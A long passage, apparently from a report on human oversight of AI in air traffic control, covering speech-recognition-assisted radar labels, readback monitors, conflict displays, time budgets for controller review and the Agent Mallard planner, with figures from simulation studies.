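Suppose instead that 10 per cent of transmissions are noisy and 44 per cent of those lead to an error, against 4 per cent of the clear ones. The average error rate is still 8 per cent, but a controller who reviewed only the noisy transmissions would see more than half of all the errors, compared with a tenth if errors were spread evenly. Review on exception works when the condition that triggers it picks out the likely errors. In the hiring example, the person overseeing the software has a warning tool that tracks audio quality and word error rates.

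Later components can also repair a mistake. If the recogniser produces a callsign that no aircraft in the sector has, the next component can reject it. But a wrong callsign that belongs to another aircraft in the sector passes this test, so the errors that remain are the more plausible ones.

A simulation in Sweden shows how a wrong assumption in one component can defeat the others. *Towards AI-based Air Traffic Control* (Srivatsa, Ganti and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that IBM built with LFV, the country's main air traffic control provider. The planner predicted flight paths, detected conflicts and searched for clearances to resolve them. Its components used written rules and search procedures rather than machine learning, but they passed results along much as the components in the example chain do.

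The planner handled 20 simulated runs of about two and a half hours each, with no controller involved. Eight losses of separation occurred, six of them in the ten runs with heavier traffic. The researchers attribute seven of the eight to the path prediction, which used a rate of 1,000 feet a minute for every climb and descent. Some aircraft climbed more slowly, so the planner predicted that they would be safely above other traffic when they were still passing through that traffic's level.

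The conflict detector's geometry was exact for the paths it received, so it reported no conflict in those cases. In other cases the planner found the conflict and issued an instruction, but the instruction did not keep the aircraft apart because the planner had tested it with the same assumed climb rate that was causing the errors.

A controller reading the list of conflicts would have had little chance of noticing that some were missing. Comparing actual climbs with predicted ones could have exposed the error, because an aircraft climbing at 600 feet a minute would be 400 feet below its predicted level after one minute. A useful check needs evidence from outside the component being checked.

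### How much time the checks can take

Suppose the chain detects a conflict 6 minutes before the predicted loss of separation. The manoeuvre needs 2 minutes to take effect, and the radio exchange, including the readback, takes 30 seconds:

6 minutes − 2 minutes − 0.5 minutes = 3.5 minutes

All the computation and reviews have to fit into those three and a half minutes. These figures are illustrative too. Two minutes is reasonable for a turn, because an aircraft that turns 20 degrees at 8 nautical miles a minute will be about 5 nautical miles to the side of its old path by then. Stopping a climb can work faster. The sum also assumes that the radio frequency is free and that the pilot reads the clearance back correctly the first time.

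For a single conflict, if the computation takes 10 seconds and the controller needs 20 seconds to judge the conflict and 40 to judge the proposal, 140 seconds are left. But the controller may first have to spend 90 seconds on other aircraft, and a wrong readback could take up another 30, leaving a margin of 20 seconds.

The position of an inspection point affects how much time is left to correct a mistake. A controller normally checks a recorded clearance just after giving it, often before the chain has found any conflict, so that check uses none of the three and a half minutes. If the controller notices a wrong level in the record only three minutes before the loss of separation, the manoeuvre and the radio exchange take two and a half minutes, leaving 30 seconds for the software to recalculate and the controller to judge a new proposal.

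A long review can use up the time in which a small change to a flight would be enough, even if the controller still meets the deadline. In the Swedish simulation, roughly 40 per cent of the instructions involved a large change, meaning at least 3,000 feet of altitude, 30 degrees of heading or 0.06 Mach (6 per cent of the speed of sound). Srivatsa and colleagues attribute these large changes to short notice, because the planner searched only ten minutes ahead and could not instruct aircraft outside its sector. In one case, by contrast, it found a conflict nine minutes ahead and resolved it by speeding up one aircraft by 4 knots.

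Computation can also slow down when there is least time to spare. In two of the eight losses of separation, the planner had fallen behind the incoming data and issued an instruction late or not at all. The time budget should therefore use the computing time at peak traffic, because an average from quiet periods would be too low.

### Measured delays in AIRHILT

Some measured delays come from AIRHILT, a simulation environment developed at Georgia Tech for testing systems that warn pilots and controllers of conflicts. It synchronises radio calls, camera images and surveillance data. Its parts exchange messages in fixed formats, so a researcher can replace the speech recogniser, camera-based detector or decision module without rebuilding the rest. The decision module can use written rules, a language model or both.

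Garib and colleagues describe three ways of arranging such a system:

- **Speech processing first:** software cleans up or transcribes the radio call, and the result directly informs the advisory that the pilot receives.
- **Parallel paths:** the pilot hears the original call while the software processes a copy.
- **Combined before advising:** the assistant puts speech, camera and surveillance data together before it issues any advisory.

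AIRHILT uses parallel paths by default. These give the pilot independent evidence, because a pilot who has heard the original call can notice that the software got it wrong. Combining the sources first can prevent one faulty source from causing a false warning, but the recipient cannot easily tell which source a warning came from. AIRHILT partly addresses this by attaching to each advisory a record of the radio calls, cameras and rules involved.

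The demonstration system used Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI that the researchers had trained further on air traffic recordings. Written rules determined when the system issued a warning, and a language model could only reword the warnings. If confidence in a parsed radio call fell below 0.8, the system asked for clarification, which is a form of review on exception.

The researchers tested it on runway conflicts. In one scenario, the tower clears an arriving aircraft to land on runway 01, but the pilot reads back runway 19, which is the same strip used in the opposite direction. The tower answers "roger" and later clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01.

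Each type of runway conflict had ten runs, with varying visibility and radio noise. On average, the speech recogniser took about 5.9 seconds and the camera-based detector about 0.4 seconds. The first warning came about 7.7 seconds after the point each scenario marks as the start of the conflict. These times can't simply be added together, because speech and vision ran at the same time and each measurement started from a different event. The speech recogniser's time is measured from the transmission time, so it may include some of the time the speaker spent talking.

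The results show that such a chain can produce a warning within seconds and that speech recognition was the slowest part measured. A delay of 5.9 seconds would use less than 3 per cent of the three and a half minutes available in the en route example. The same delay is far more serious on a runway, where one of AIRHILT's rules triggers its strongest warning when the runway is occupied and an aircraft is 8 seconds or less away.

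The averages do not show whether the warnings came early enough to prevent a collision, or how often the system missed a conflict or raised a false alarm. They cover only one of AIRHILT's six scenario groups, and the researchers had not yet tried to make the system fast. The researchers also had not run controlled studies with pilots or controllers, so a designer cannot use the 7.7 seconds to estimate how soon someone would act.

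### How much detail to show

After choosing an inspection point, the designer must decide how much the controller sees there. For Northair 52's expected path, the display could show only when the aircraft will pass flight level 340, or it could show the whole predicted climb and the wind and speed estimates used to predict it.

In *Designing for Oversight* (2026), Ranjani Narayanan and Karen Feigh empirically investigate how information abstraction and AI dependency affect human supervision in decision-making teams. Information abstraction is how far a display condenses the underlying details. Gaube and colleagues cite the work to support their view that today's more complex and opaque AI systems need new forms of oversight.

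*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) reports a related series of experiments in which an AI system recommended courses of action and a person made the final decision. Information about the situation made people agree more often with a system that was always right, and helped them work out when and how a system that made mistakes went wrong. Making the information more or less abstract did not change task performance, trust or shared awareness of the situation.

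The experiment with an imperfect system is the most relevant to oversight, because a system that never errs needs no checking. The experiment's results support showing the controller some of the information behind an output. The finding on abstraction suggests that designers have some freedom to choose whichever version is quickest to read, though this may not hold for levels of detail the researchers didn't test. A controller with a radio call waiting may also have less time to study the screen than the participants had.

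The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes between AI that helps people understand events and AI that helps them decide. Its committee expects the first kind to be the most useful and the least likely to make people lose track of what is happening. AI that helps people decide may be useful if they can easily understand why it gives its advice. When software proposes a way to resolve a conflict, this means showing at least the aircraft in conflict and the cleared level that the software assumed.

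Controllers seem to learn the traffic partly by searching for conflicts, so a list of conflicts may work better as a check on their own search than as a replacement for it.

### One network instead of a chain

A single network lacks these inspection points but may be more accurate, because it loses no information between components. The size of any gain is unknown, because the argument is not based on a comparison of the two designs handling the same traffic.

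Suppose, for illustration, that the single network is right 95 per cent of the time and the chain 92 per cent. In 1,000 items, the network makes 50 errors and the chain makes 80. If the controller catches half of the network's errors by looking at the final clearances, 25 remain. To leave only 25 with the chain, the controller would have to catch 55 of the 80, or about 69 per cent. The inspection points are worth having only if they raise the controller's detection rate from half to at least that level.

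Checking intermediate outputs might help controllers catch errors, because a wrong level is easier to recognise in a recorded clearance than in its effect on a proposal several steps later. But these checks also take time, and an overloaded controller may check several outputs less carefully than they would have checked one.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that when AI agents turn a user's goal into a plan and then carry it out, each step creates its own conditions for failure. A single network for air traffic control would have no hand-overs, but it would still have to turn sounds into an instruction and the instruction into a future position. It could go wrong at either step, and the controller would see only the resulting clearance.

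Separate components also make failures easier to trace. Srivatsa and colleagues could connect most of the losses of separation to the assumed climb rate and propose replacing it with more accurate aircraft data. If a single network had learned a similar false assumption, engineers would have to work backwards from its bad clearances to find it. After retraining, they would have to test the whole network again, since any part of its behaviour could have changed.

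A chain can keep some of the information that a plain transcript would lose. Suppose the recogniser gives "three four zero" a probability of 55 per cent and "three seven zero" 45 per cent. It could pass both readings to the path predictor. Only the higher level would bring Northair 52 into conflict with Coastline 318, so the software would prompt the controller to confirm which level they had cleared. The controller can answer in a second or two, and the prompt appears only when the answer affects whether there is a conflict. This approach needs extra computation, and some prompts will concern readings that turn out to be wrong.

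Designers can also confine the learned component to a less dangerous job. The Swedish planner searched possible changes of speed, heading and level for ones it predicted to be safe. It could show the separation a recommended action would produce, or the new conflict a rejected action would cause. The researchers suggested that a learned model could later rank the safe actions. A poor ranking might waste fuel or annoy the controller, but every option would have passed the same separation test.

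That test still depends on the predicted paths, as the fixed climb rate showed. With this design, the system could log the ranking, which would leave the controller more time for the recorded clearances and for aircraft that depart from their predicted paths.

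## Making recognised speech and recorded clearances correctable

Of the outputs in the example chain, the structured clearance has the most direct test evidence on how well controllers correct a machine's mistakes.

The tests grew out of an effort to save typing. Controllers traditionally noted every clearance on a paper strip (Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2016, *Reducing Controller Workload with Automatic Speech Recognition*). Other software can read the electronic strips and radar labels that replaced paper, but Kleinert, Helmke and colleagues point out in *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech Recognition Assisted Radar Label Maintenance* that these tend to add to the controller's workload. The controller says each clearance to the pilot and then enters it by mouse.

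Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, built software that recognises the controller's spoken clearances and enters them in the radar labels. The controller corrects by hand whatever the software gets wrong or rejects, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition to increase ATM efficiency* (Helmke, 2016). In a 2015 simulation of the approach to Düsseldorf, eight German and Austrian controllers spent a third as much time on radar labels with the software as without it.

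### From a radio call to an entry on the display

DLR and its partners developed the idea further in a European project called HAAWAII. Its architecture can highlight the callsign a controller has just spoken and fill in radar labels, among other uses, as Motlicek, Wiese and colleagues (2023) describe. In autumn 2022 twelve controllers from Austro Control, Austria's air traffic control provider, tried the label function in a simulation of the approach to Vienna. In that system, the clearance for Northair 52 would pass through these steps:

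1. The controller holds down the transmit button and says "Northair five two, climb flight level three seven zero". The recogniser produces words while the controller is still speaking.
2. The software compares the callsign with those of the aircraft now in the airspace.
3. It extracts the callsign, the type of command, the value and the unit.
4. The number 370 appears in purple in Northair 52's label, with one mark to accept it and another to reject it.
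5. The controller accepts the value, rejects it or picks another from a menu. If the controller does nothing for ten seconds, the software accepts the value.

The last step is a minor example of a system acting unless someone stops it. This is less dangerous than letting software issue a clearance, because the system only accepts a record of what someone has already said. The ten seconds also roughly coincide with the pilot's readback, when the controller is already thinking about that aircraft.

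Accepted values turn the same light green as every other clearance, so after the ten seconds, a level the controller has checked presumably looks like one nobody has read. A designer who wants later corrections could leave a small mark on the unchecked values.

### Word errors and command errors

A speech recogniser's word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken. The command error rate is more useful for oversight. It is the share of commands in which the software gets something wrong, such as the aircraft, instruction or value.

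*Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* gives an example of how far word accuracy and command accuracy can differ. A controller tells a Lufthansa flight to give way to an Air France aircraft, continue along two taxiways and stop before a third. The recogniser gets three of the 21 words wrong, writing "to" for "two", "frans" for "france" and "holding" for "hold". The word error rate is 14 per cent, yet the software extracts every command correctly. If the recogniser had instead got only the number of the last taxiway wrong, the word error rate would have been under 5 per cent, but the aircraft's recorded stopping point would have been wrong.

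In the Vienna trials the word error rate was 3.1 per cent overall, but ranged from 0.7 to 8.2 per cent between controllers. At 3.1 per cent, about a quarter of nine-word clearances would contain a mistake if errors were independent. The software still got 92.1 per cent of commands completely right, while it got 2.8 per cent wrong and rejected 5.1 per cent.

A rejection is easier to deal with than an error because it leaves the cell without a new value, so the controller can see that an entry is needed. An error fills the cell with a wrong number that looks like any other.

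Almost all the failures began with the recogniser. When the researchers gave the later software perfect transcripts, it extracted 99.1 per cent of commands correctly. The list of aircraft in the airspace mattered even more. Without it, and with the recogniser's transcripts, the software got only 66.9 per cent of commands right and 22.1 per cent wrong. Tests of such a system should therefore include times when surveillance data are late or missing.

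Good results in Vienna are also weak evidence of how well a recogniser will handle other voices and radios. *ASTRA* (Chew, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recognisers for a training simulator built by Singapore's air force. On Singaporean-accented aviation speech, off-the-shelf systems had word error rates of up to 107.8 per cent, which is possible because extra words count as errors. Further training reduced the rate to 23.45 per cent. The paper also cites a family of recognisers tuned for air traffic control whose word error rate was 1.19 per cent on one collection of recordings and 16.74 per cent on another. A control centre would need to measure command errors on its own frequencies, with its own staff.

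### What controllers left uncorrected

Each of the twelve controllers in the Vienna trials worked four main runs of 35 minutes, two with speech support and two without. Traffic was either 30 or 42 arrivals an hour. Afterwards the researchers transcribed every radio call and compared what each label should have contained at each moment with what it did contain. The table gives the errors that remained after the controllers made corrections, adjusted for the practice they gained between runs.

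| Label field | Mouse only: commands | Missing or wrong | Never spoken | With speech support: commands | Missing or wrong | Never spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 1,950 | 58 | 11 | 1,978 | 19 | 15 |
| Speed | 1,102 | 70 | 15 | 1,183 | 17 | 2 |
| Heading | 936 | 108 | 4 | 894 | 13 | 10 |
| Waypoint | 598 | 29 | 11 | 604 | 18 | 24 |
| Approach clearance or frequency change | 1,367 | 13 | 12 | 1,372 | 34 | 15 |
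| All fields, including route and descent rate | 6,317 | 380 | 65 | 6,384 | 130 | 68 |

Errors amounted to 7 per cent of commands with the mouse alone and 3.1 per cent with speech support. An earlier count of the same runs gave higher figures, 11 and 4 per cent, partly because it included headings that Vienna's controllers do not normally enter.

The improvement came entirely from entries that people would otherwise have left out or mistyped. The number of recorded values that nobody had spoken did not fall. A misheard callsign can produce such a value by putting the new level on another aircraft's label. The controller, looking at the right aircraft, sees no change there, and the false entry is elsewhere on the screen. Controllers in the trial said wrong callsigns were a particular nuisance.

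Altitude matters most for separation. With speech support, 34 altitude errors remained after 14 hours of simulated work, or about one every 25 minutes, compared with about one every 12 minutes with the mouse. Despite this improvement, a conflict detector that reads these labels would use the wrong altitude fairly often.

For approach clearances and frequency changes, however, more entries were missing with speech support than without it. These entries appeared in a line of the label that stayed hidden until the controller moved the mouse over it. The experimenters had designed the display this way and expected the result, but it is a useful warning that people will not correct a field they cannot see.

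The totals allow only a rough estimate of how many of the software's errors the controllers caught. With speech support, the controllers changed values by mouse 126 times and left 198 errors. If each change fixed one error, they caught 39 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because the count omits clicks that only cleared a value and because some controllers repeated a clearance, which gave the software another chance to recognise it. Even so, a designer should hesitate to assume that a controller will catch 80 per cent of errors, the figure used in the arithmetic for the example chain.

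The researchers argued that other tools, including the short-term conflict alert, would stop an uncorrected entry from becoming dangerous. This is only partly reassuring, because some of those tools compare the aircraft's behaviour with the level recorded in the same label. The researchers also suggested tracking the controller's eyes and drawing attention to any new value the controller had not looked at within a certain time. The controller would then be reminded of missed entries instead of having to review every entry live.

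### How much time the controllers saved

With speech support, the time controllers spent entering clearances by hand over those 14 hours fell from 12,800 seconds to 405, according to Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Radar Label Maintenance Support Increases Safety*. That is a drop from a quarter of their working time to less than 1 per cent.

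The saving is likely to be smaller in practice, for two reasons. The trial required controllers to enter every command, which they do not have to do at work in Vienna, so the mouse-only runs were more laborious than their normal job. The 405 seconds also cover only clicking and selecting, not the time it takes to read a purple number and decide that it is right.

A second measure suggests that controllers did gain some spare attention. For ten minutes of each run, they could use free moments to solve puzzles on a separate screen, each asking for the colour of a printed word that named a different colour. In heavy traffic they solved about 34 with speech support and 20 without. The runs included no emergencies, runway closures or departures, so it is unclear how much of this gain would remain in more demanding conditions.

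The evidence supports the claim that, for routine arrivals, the labels were more accurate with the software and a controller than with a controller alone. This is a narrower claim than Helmke and colleagues' conclusion that such systems were reliable enough for control rooms.

In a tower simulation, ten Lithuanian and Austrian controllers had a lower workload when speech recognition software filled in their electronic flight strips, even though it recognised only 90 per cent of commands and 94 per cent of callsigns.

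The apron trials took place in the training simulator of Fraport, which runs Frankfurt airport. Apron controllers direct aircraft between the parking stands and the taxiways. The software also discarded contradictory commands. If it recognised two destinations for one aircraft in a single call, it dropped both. This prevents a false entry, but the controller has to notice that neither command was entered.

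One of the apron controllers said that having to verify each call left them less free in their timing, and that when a callsign failed to light up, they wondered why. Another found the delay acceptable because the result appeared during the readback. A third admitted that if a correction takes too long, "you leave it out", reasoning that the record mattered little if the pilot did the right thing. That is sensible when the record is only a note, but risky when a path predictor uses it as input.

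### Checking the pilot's readback

So far the software has processed only the controller's speech. If it also processes the pilot's, it can compare the two and warn of an incorrect readback. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2021) worked on this problem in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety*, with partners including Isavia, Iceland's air traffic control provider.

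Checking a pilot's readback is harder than filling in labels because the software has to recognise a second, often noisier voice and work out which instruction the pilot is answering. Pilots also shorten callsigns and rephrase instructions, so a pilot told to "descend four thousand feet" may reply "going down four thousand". In 2023 the project's researchers still described progress as limited.

An aircraft can also deviate from a clearance that its pilot read back correctly. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, note that the readback checker for Iceland's en route airspace uses surveillance data to narrow down the callsign but does not check what the aircraft does next. Their own system, published in August 2026, does both.

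### A monitor that applies written rules to radio calls

The monitor combines learned components with written rules. A speech recogniser trained on air traffic recordings turns each call into text. A language model then converts the text into a fixed format, enforced by the software, that records who spoke, which aircraft they meant, and what the instruction or reply was.

The next step links the call to an aircraft by comparing the callsign with surveillance data. The monitor then puts the calls and the aircraft's movements into one list in order of time, called a trace. In an example from the paper, the trace for an aircraft with the callsign AZA545 has three entries:

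| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The controller tells AZA545 to descend to flight level 120 | Radio |
| 8 seconds | The pilot reads back flight level 120 | Radio |
| 20 seconds | AZA545 is descending | Surveillance |

The rules come from the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. One of them requires a readback for every descent instruction. In simplified notation:

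**G** ( instruction(AZA545, 120) → **F**≤30 readback(AZA545, 120) )

**G** means the rule applies at every point in the trace. The arrow means "if this happens, then", and **F**≤30 means "at some point within the next 30 seconds". Here the readback arrives after 8 seconds, so the crew has met the obligation. A separate rule checks that the aircraft starts to descend after the readback.

If the pilot says nothing, the monitor's result is inconclusive at 15 seconds and it raises no alarm, because a readback could still arrive in time. After 30 seconds, it reports a violation, along with the broken rule, the point in the trace where the rule failed, and the facts that held there. The controller can see that AZA545 received an instruction to descend to flight level 120 and that no matching reply followed.

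A warning that shows the software detected no readback is much easier to check than one that gives no reason. If the controller remembers hearing the readback, they know the software missed it and can ignore the alarm without studying the whole traffic situation.

Luvini and colleagues chose the 30-second limit themselves, since ICAO's procedures set no deadline for a readback. If the pilot wrongly reads back flight level 110, this rule by itself triggers a warning only after 30 seconds, just as if the pilot had not replied. An aircraft descending at 1,200 feet a minute would descend 600 feet in that time. A shorter limit would give earlier warnings but raise more false alarms about pilots who are slow to answer.

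The trace omits calls that the software cannot interpret or link to an aircraft. An omitted readback causes the monitor to raise a false alarm, which brings the mistake to someone's attention, but if an instruction is omitted, no obligation begins and the monitor has nothing to check. The controller therefore needs to see the discarded calls as well as the violations.

The monitor has no step for a controller to correct a misheard call. Adding one looks feasible, because rechecking the rules typically takes about a tenth of a second of computing time per event.

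### Why the accuracy figures differ

Luvini and colleagues report a perfect score on 1,495 synthetic cases and an F1 of 0.85 on real traffic. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of real violations that the monitor finds.

For the synthetic cases, the researchers altered 255 events from real recordings in known ways, such as deleting a readback or moving it half a second past the deadline. This produced 664 cases that obeyed the rules and 831 that broke them, covering five of the eight families of rules. The monitor classified all of them correctly. This tested the rule-checking code, and it shows that the monitor classifies cases correctly when the facts in the trace are right.

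The real traffic came from Allegheny County Airport near Pittsburgh. The researchers listened to three busy hours of radio calls and marked every violation without seeing the monitor's output. They found 12, mostly involving readbacks. This time the monitor had to work from the audio, so each misheard number or callsign could produce a false alarm or hide a violation.

The precision was 0.79 and the recall 0.92, which corresponds to finding 11 of the 12 violations and raising three false alarms. With so few cases, missing one more violation would have lowered the recall to 0.83. The rules were the same in both tests, so the gap between the scores reflects errors in recognising and parsing speech.

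The 0.85 comes from the larger of two language models that the researchers recommend, and they intend it for reviewing recordings afterwards. For live use they suggest the smaller model, which has an F1 of 0.62. Its scores on the same three hours correspond to eight violations found, four missed and six false alarms. The smaller model typically takes 0.3 seconds to parse a call and the larger one 1.6 seconds.

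The larger model makes fewer mistakes but takes 1.3 seconds longer, which seems acceptable given a 30-second deadline. However, the researchers timed each stage separately, and the larger model might fall behind on a busy frequency, so it would need to be tested under a full load before being chosen for live use. Luvini and colleagues call for trials with controllers to find out how to present the alarms, including false ones.

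Brusset, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *V2TATC*, trained a system on radio calls and flight paths from the San Francisco Bay Area. It represents each call and each path as a point, and places a call close to the path of the aircraft it addressed. A large distance between the two could reveal an aircraft that is not following its instruction. But without written rules, the controller cannot tell from the distance which instruction the pilot has broken, or whether the software misrecognised the call. According to the paper, speech recognition tools are beginning to enter service, but control rooms rarely connect them to surveillance data.

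### Two accidents replayed

Serious violations are too rare to appear in three hours of recordings, so Luvini and colleagues also reconstructed two accidents from the official investigation reports.

In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The controller responsible was overloaded. The collision avoidance system on one aircraft, a Tupolev, issued an instruction to climb, but the crew were descending on the controller's instruction. ICAO procedures give the onboard system priority. In the reconstruction, the monitor flags the contradiction 31 seconds before the collision. Two seconds later the controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the monitor flags that instruction too.

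Despite the thirty-one-second margin, the controller would have had to read and understand the alarm in two seconds to prevent the second instruction. The monitor also needs the onboard system's messages to the crew. The researchers supplied these from the investigation, but a live system would have to receive them from the aircraft, pick them up from radio calls or infer them from the flight paths.

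In 2006 a Comair regional jet at Lexington, Kentucky, took off from a runway that was too short, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The crew had clearance to taxi to runway 22 but lined up on runway 26. The monitor compares the runway named on the radio with the one the aircraft is on. It reports the wrong runway 35 seconds before the impact and the take-off 19 seconds before, when the aircraft is already accelerating.

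An earlier alarm comes 77 seconds before the impact, because the take-off clearance did not name a runway. Although no rule in 2006 required the clearance to name one, this alarm is still the most promising of the warnings for a controller, who could have responded by repeating the clearance with the runway number before the aircraft reached the runway.

Both replays use radio calls and positions that investigators had spent months establishing. They show that the rules fit these accidents and that the deadlines would have expired before the crashes. The replays do not test whether the speech recogniser would have transcribed the calls correctly on the night, or whether a controller would have acted on the alarms.

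## Showing predicted conflicts and proposed solutions so that controllers can judge them

Controllers can correct a recorded clearance because they remember what they said to the pilot, but they can't use memory to check a conflict predicted five minutes ahead. To judge whether the prediction is right and whether the proposed clearance would resolve the conflict, they have to compare the software's output with the radar picture and what they know of the traffic. How long this takes depends largely on what the display shows.

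### What a controller needs to see

For Northair 52 and Coastline 318, a useful display might contain the following items. The third aircraft, Redwing 7, is invented too.

| Item | In the example | What the controller can check |
|---|---|---|
| Closest approach | 2.8 miles and 300 feet apart, in 5 minutes 15 seconds | Whether the radar picture fits |
| Assumed clearances | Northair 52 to 370, Coastline 318 level at 350 | Whether they gave these clearances |
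| Uncertainty | Conflict at any climb rate from about 900 to 1,430 feet a minute | Whether Northair 52 is climbing at such a rate |
| Action and trigger | Stop Northair 52 at 340, issue now | Whether the crew still has time to level off |
| Side effects | Northair 52 reaches the next sector 3,000 feet below the agreed level | Whether that sector will accept it |
| Rejected alternative | A right turn takes Northair 52 within 4 miles of Redwing 7 | Whether Redwing 7 is still on that route |

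The controller can check the assumed clearances in a second or two, and a mistake there makes everything below it in the table unreliable.

A single predicted distance is misleading because the actual distance depends on the climb rate. In the example, the aircraft are less than 5 miles apart for about 44 seconds. If Northair 52 climbs more slowly than 900 feet a minute, it will still be safely below Coastline 318 during those seconds. If it climbs faster than 1,430 feet a minute, it will already be safely above. A controller who knows that this type of aircraft climbs poorly at high altitude can use this range of climb rates, whereas a single figure of "300 feet" is more precise than the prediction justifies.

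*Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that calculates several of these items. The tool is part of AWARE, a European project to build an AI assistant for en route controllers, but it uses fixed algorithms. It looks 15 minutes ahead and gives, for each pair of aircraft, the separation at their closest point, the time and distance to that point, and whether each aircraft is climbing, descending or level, both now and at that point.

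The tool also lists pairs of aircraft that it predicts will pass between 5 and 10 miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. These pairs are not conflicts, but controllers usually want to know about them. If a slightly wrong prediction keeps a real conflict off the main list, the controller can still see the pair here and question the prediction.

To find the moment of closest approach, the tool has to combine miles and feet. Ordinary geometry would treat 500 feet as far closer than 2.5 miles, although each is half the separation minimum. The tool therefore converts feet into miles in the ratio of the two minimums:

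score = horizontal separation + vertical separation × (5 miles ÷ 1,000 feet)

For Northair 52 and Coastline 318 this gives 2.8 + 1.5 = 4.3. The score is useful inside the software but would be a poor guide for controllers on its own. Two aircraft 5.5 miles apart at the same level score 5.5, and so do two aircraft 4.5 miles apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically, but only the second pair has lost separation.

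When the tool finds a conflict, it calculates several solutions and checks each against the other traffic. It checks each solution three times, with the change taking effect immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and marks it conflict-free only if it passes all three checks. The delays are a sensible allowance for the time a controller takes to read and speak, since Northair 52 climbs 600 feet in half a minute. After 30 seconds, the tool calculates again. Because it stores the candidates separately, a display could also show what was wrong with the solutions the tool didn't propose.

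AWARE's designers are less clear about whether the assistant needs the controller's approval before acting. They write that in execution mode, the assistant carries out a solution after informing the controller for a set period, initially 30 seconds, which suggests that it acts unless the controller stops it. But they also write that the controller decides whether to accept the solution and that the assistant acts if the controller does, which suggests that it waits for approval. Pérez-Castán and colleagues leave the details of both this mode and a purely advisory one to later work.

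### Agent Mallard, a planner built for inspection

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, describes Agent Mallard, a program that plans clearances for all the aircraft in a sector. It is meant to let people inspect every step from conflict to clearance. Agent Mallard follows written rules and a list of strategies made by experts, so it is not a learned component, but it does the same job as the last learned component in the example chain.

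Mallard is easier to follow partly because it chooses from so few options. It is meant for airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes, with an extra lane 3.5 miles to either side of the centreline, and it picks a lane, a level and sometimes a speed. In ordinary airspace, a controller who gives headings in steps of 5 degrees can send an aircraft in 72 directions, and has about 20 levels to choose from between 20,000 and 40,000 feet.

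A controller can check some of the system's solutions with mental arithmetic. If two aircraft are approaching head-on and each moves to the lane on its own left, they end up in lanes 7 miles apart. The navigation standard keeps each aircraft within 1 mile of its lane, so the two aircraft stay at least 5 miles apart.

The planning cycle repeats every few seconds:

1. Mallard gives each aircraft the most efficient plan, as if there were no other traffic.
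2. It simulates the next hour for every aircraft in the sector and those due within 15 minutes.
3. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by how the aircraft are moving vertically, the angle between their tracks and which is faster. There are 36 possible classes.
4. It tries strategies in a fixed order. The library includes moving both aircraft to parallel lanes, sending one lower or higher, exchanging levels while they are in separate lanes, and matching speeds so that one follows the other.
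5. It puts the strategy into the two flight plans, changing only the part that caused the conflict, and simulates the whole sector again. If a new conflict appears, it tries to solve that as well. After three changes without a complete solution, it goes back and tries another strategy.
6. It accepts the first plan that keeps all the aircraft apart.

The simulations are designed to include different winds, slow responses from pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact, during which each aircraft carries on with its last clearance. A plan that depends on a second instruction can fail the radio-loss test. NATS similarly teaches its trainees that an instruction should be safe even if no other follows.

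Mallard ties each instruction to a condition instead of a clock time. For example, an aircraft might rejoin its route once it has passed the other aircraft, however long that takes in the wind. The plan records the condition, the instruction and a second condition that shows the aircraft has complied. A controller can check on the radar whether the first condition has been met.

Controllers can replay a trace of these steps. For the example pair, the trace might show a crossing conflict between a level aircraft and a climbing one, the strategy of keeping one below the other, and the change from 370 to 340 in Northair 52's plan. If the proposal is poor, the controller can tell whether the program misidentified the conflict or chose the wrong remedy.

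Mallard stops at the first safe plan, though, so its trace contains nothing about the strategies further down the list. A controller who asks why it didn't match the aircraft's speeds may learn only that it found another safe plan first. AWARE's stored candidates would be more useful for answering that question.

Kent and colleagues propose two displays. One, for trainees and instructors, would show the full trace, with each aircraft's planned instructions and a timeline they can move back and forth. The other, for live control, would show the planned paths, where each instruction is due, clearances ready for review, and conflicts with suggested solutions. Controllers could still call up the reasons. The researchers have built prototypes of both but have not yet evaluated them with controllers.

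If the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a person. The researchers count this as a failure in their tests. A controller would also have the most to understand and the least time at this point, because the plan on the screen no longer applies.

The evidence so far is preliminary. Working UK controllers and instructors went through example scenarios with the researchers and said the logic broadly matched their own. Early runs in BluebirdDT, a simulator from Project Bluebird, resolved a small set of simple conflicts without creating new ones. Kent and colleagues have not yet run the full set of training scenarios or compared the results with human controllers'.

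They also accept that errors in the simulator would carry over into Mallard's decisions. The Swedish planner had the same weakness when it tested its instructions with the climb rate that was causing the trouble. Varying the wind and the pilot's response helps only if the variations include the real error. The design does not cover severe weather, which can force aircraft off their routes.

### Learned policies and the controller's own diagram

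Mallard works through a list of strategies, whereas reinforcement learning produces a policy, a function that maps the traffic situation to an action. Such a policy may turn Northair 52 by 10 degrees without ever classifying the conflict or comparing a turn with a level change, so there are no such steps to replay.

Kent and colleagues, who are building a rival system, also complain that these policies tend to make constant small adjustments to heading and speed, which would be a nuisance to pilots. They do cite a method that combines the adjustments into single instructions. An engineer could run a learned policy's proposal through the same simulations as Mallard's and show the controller the predicted separation. That would help the controller judge whether the action is safe, but it wouldn't show what the policy was responding to.

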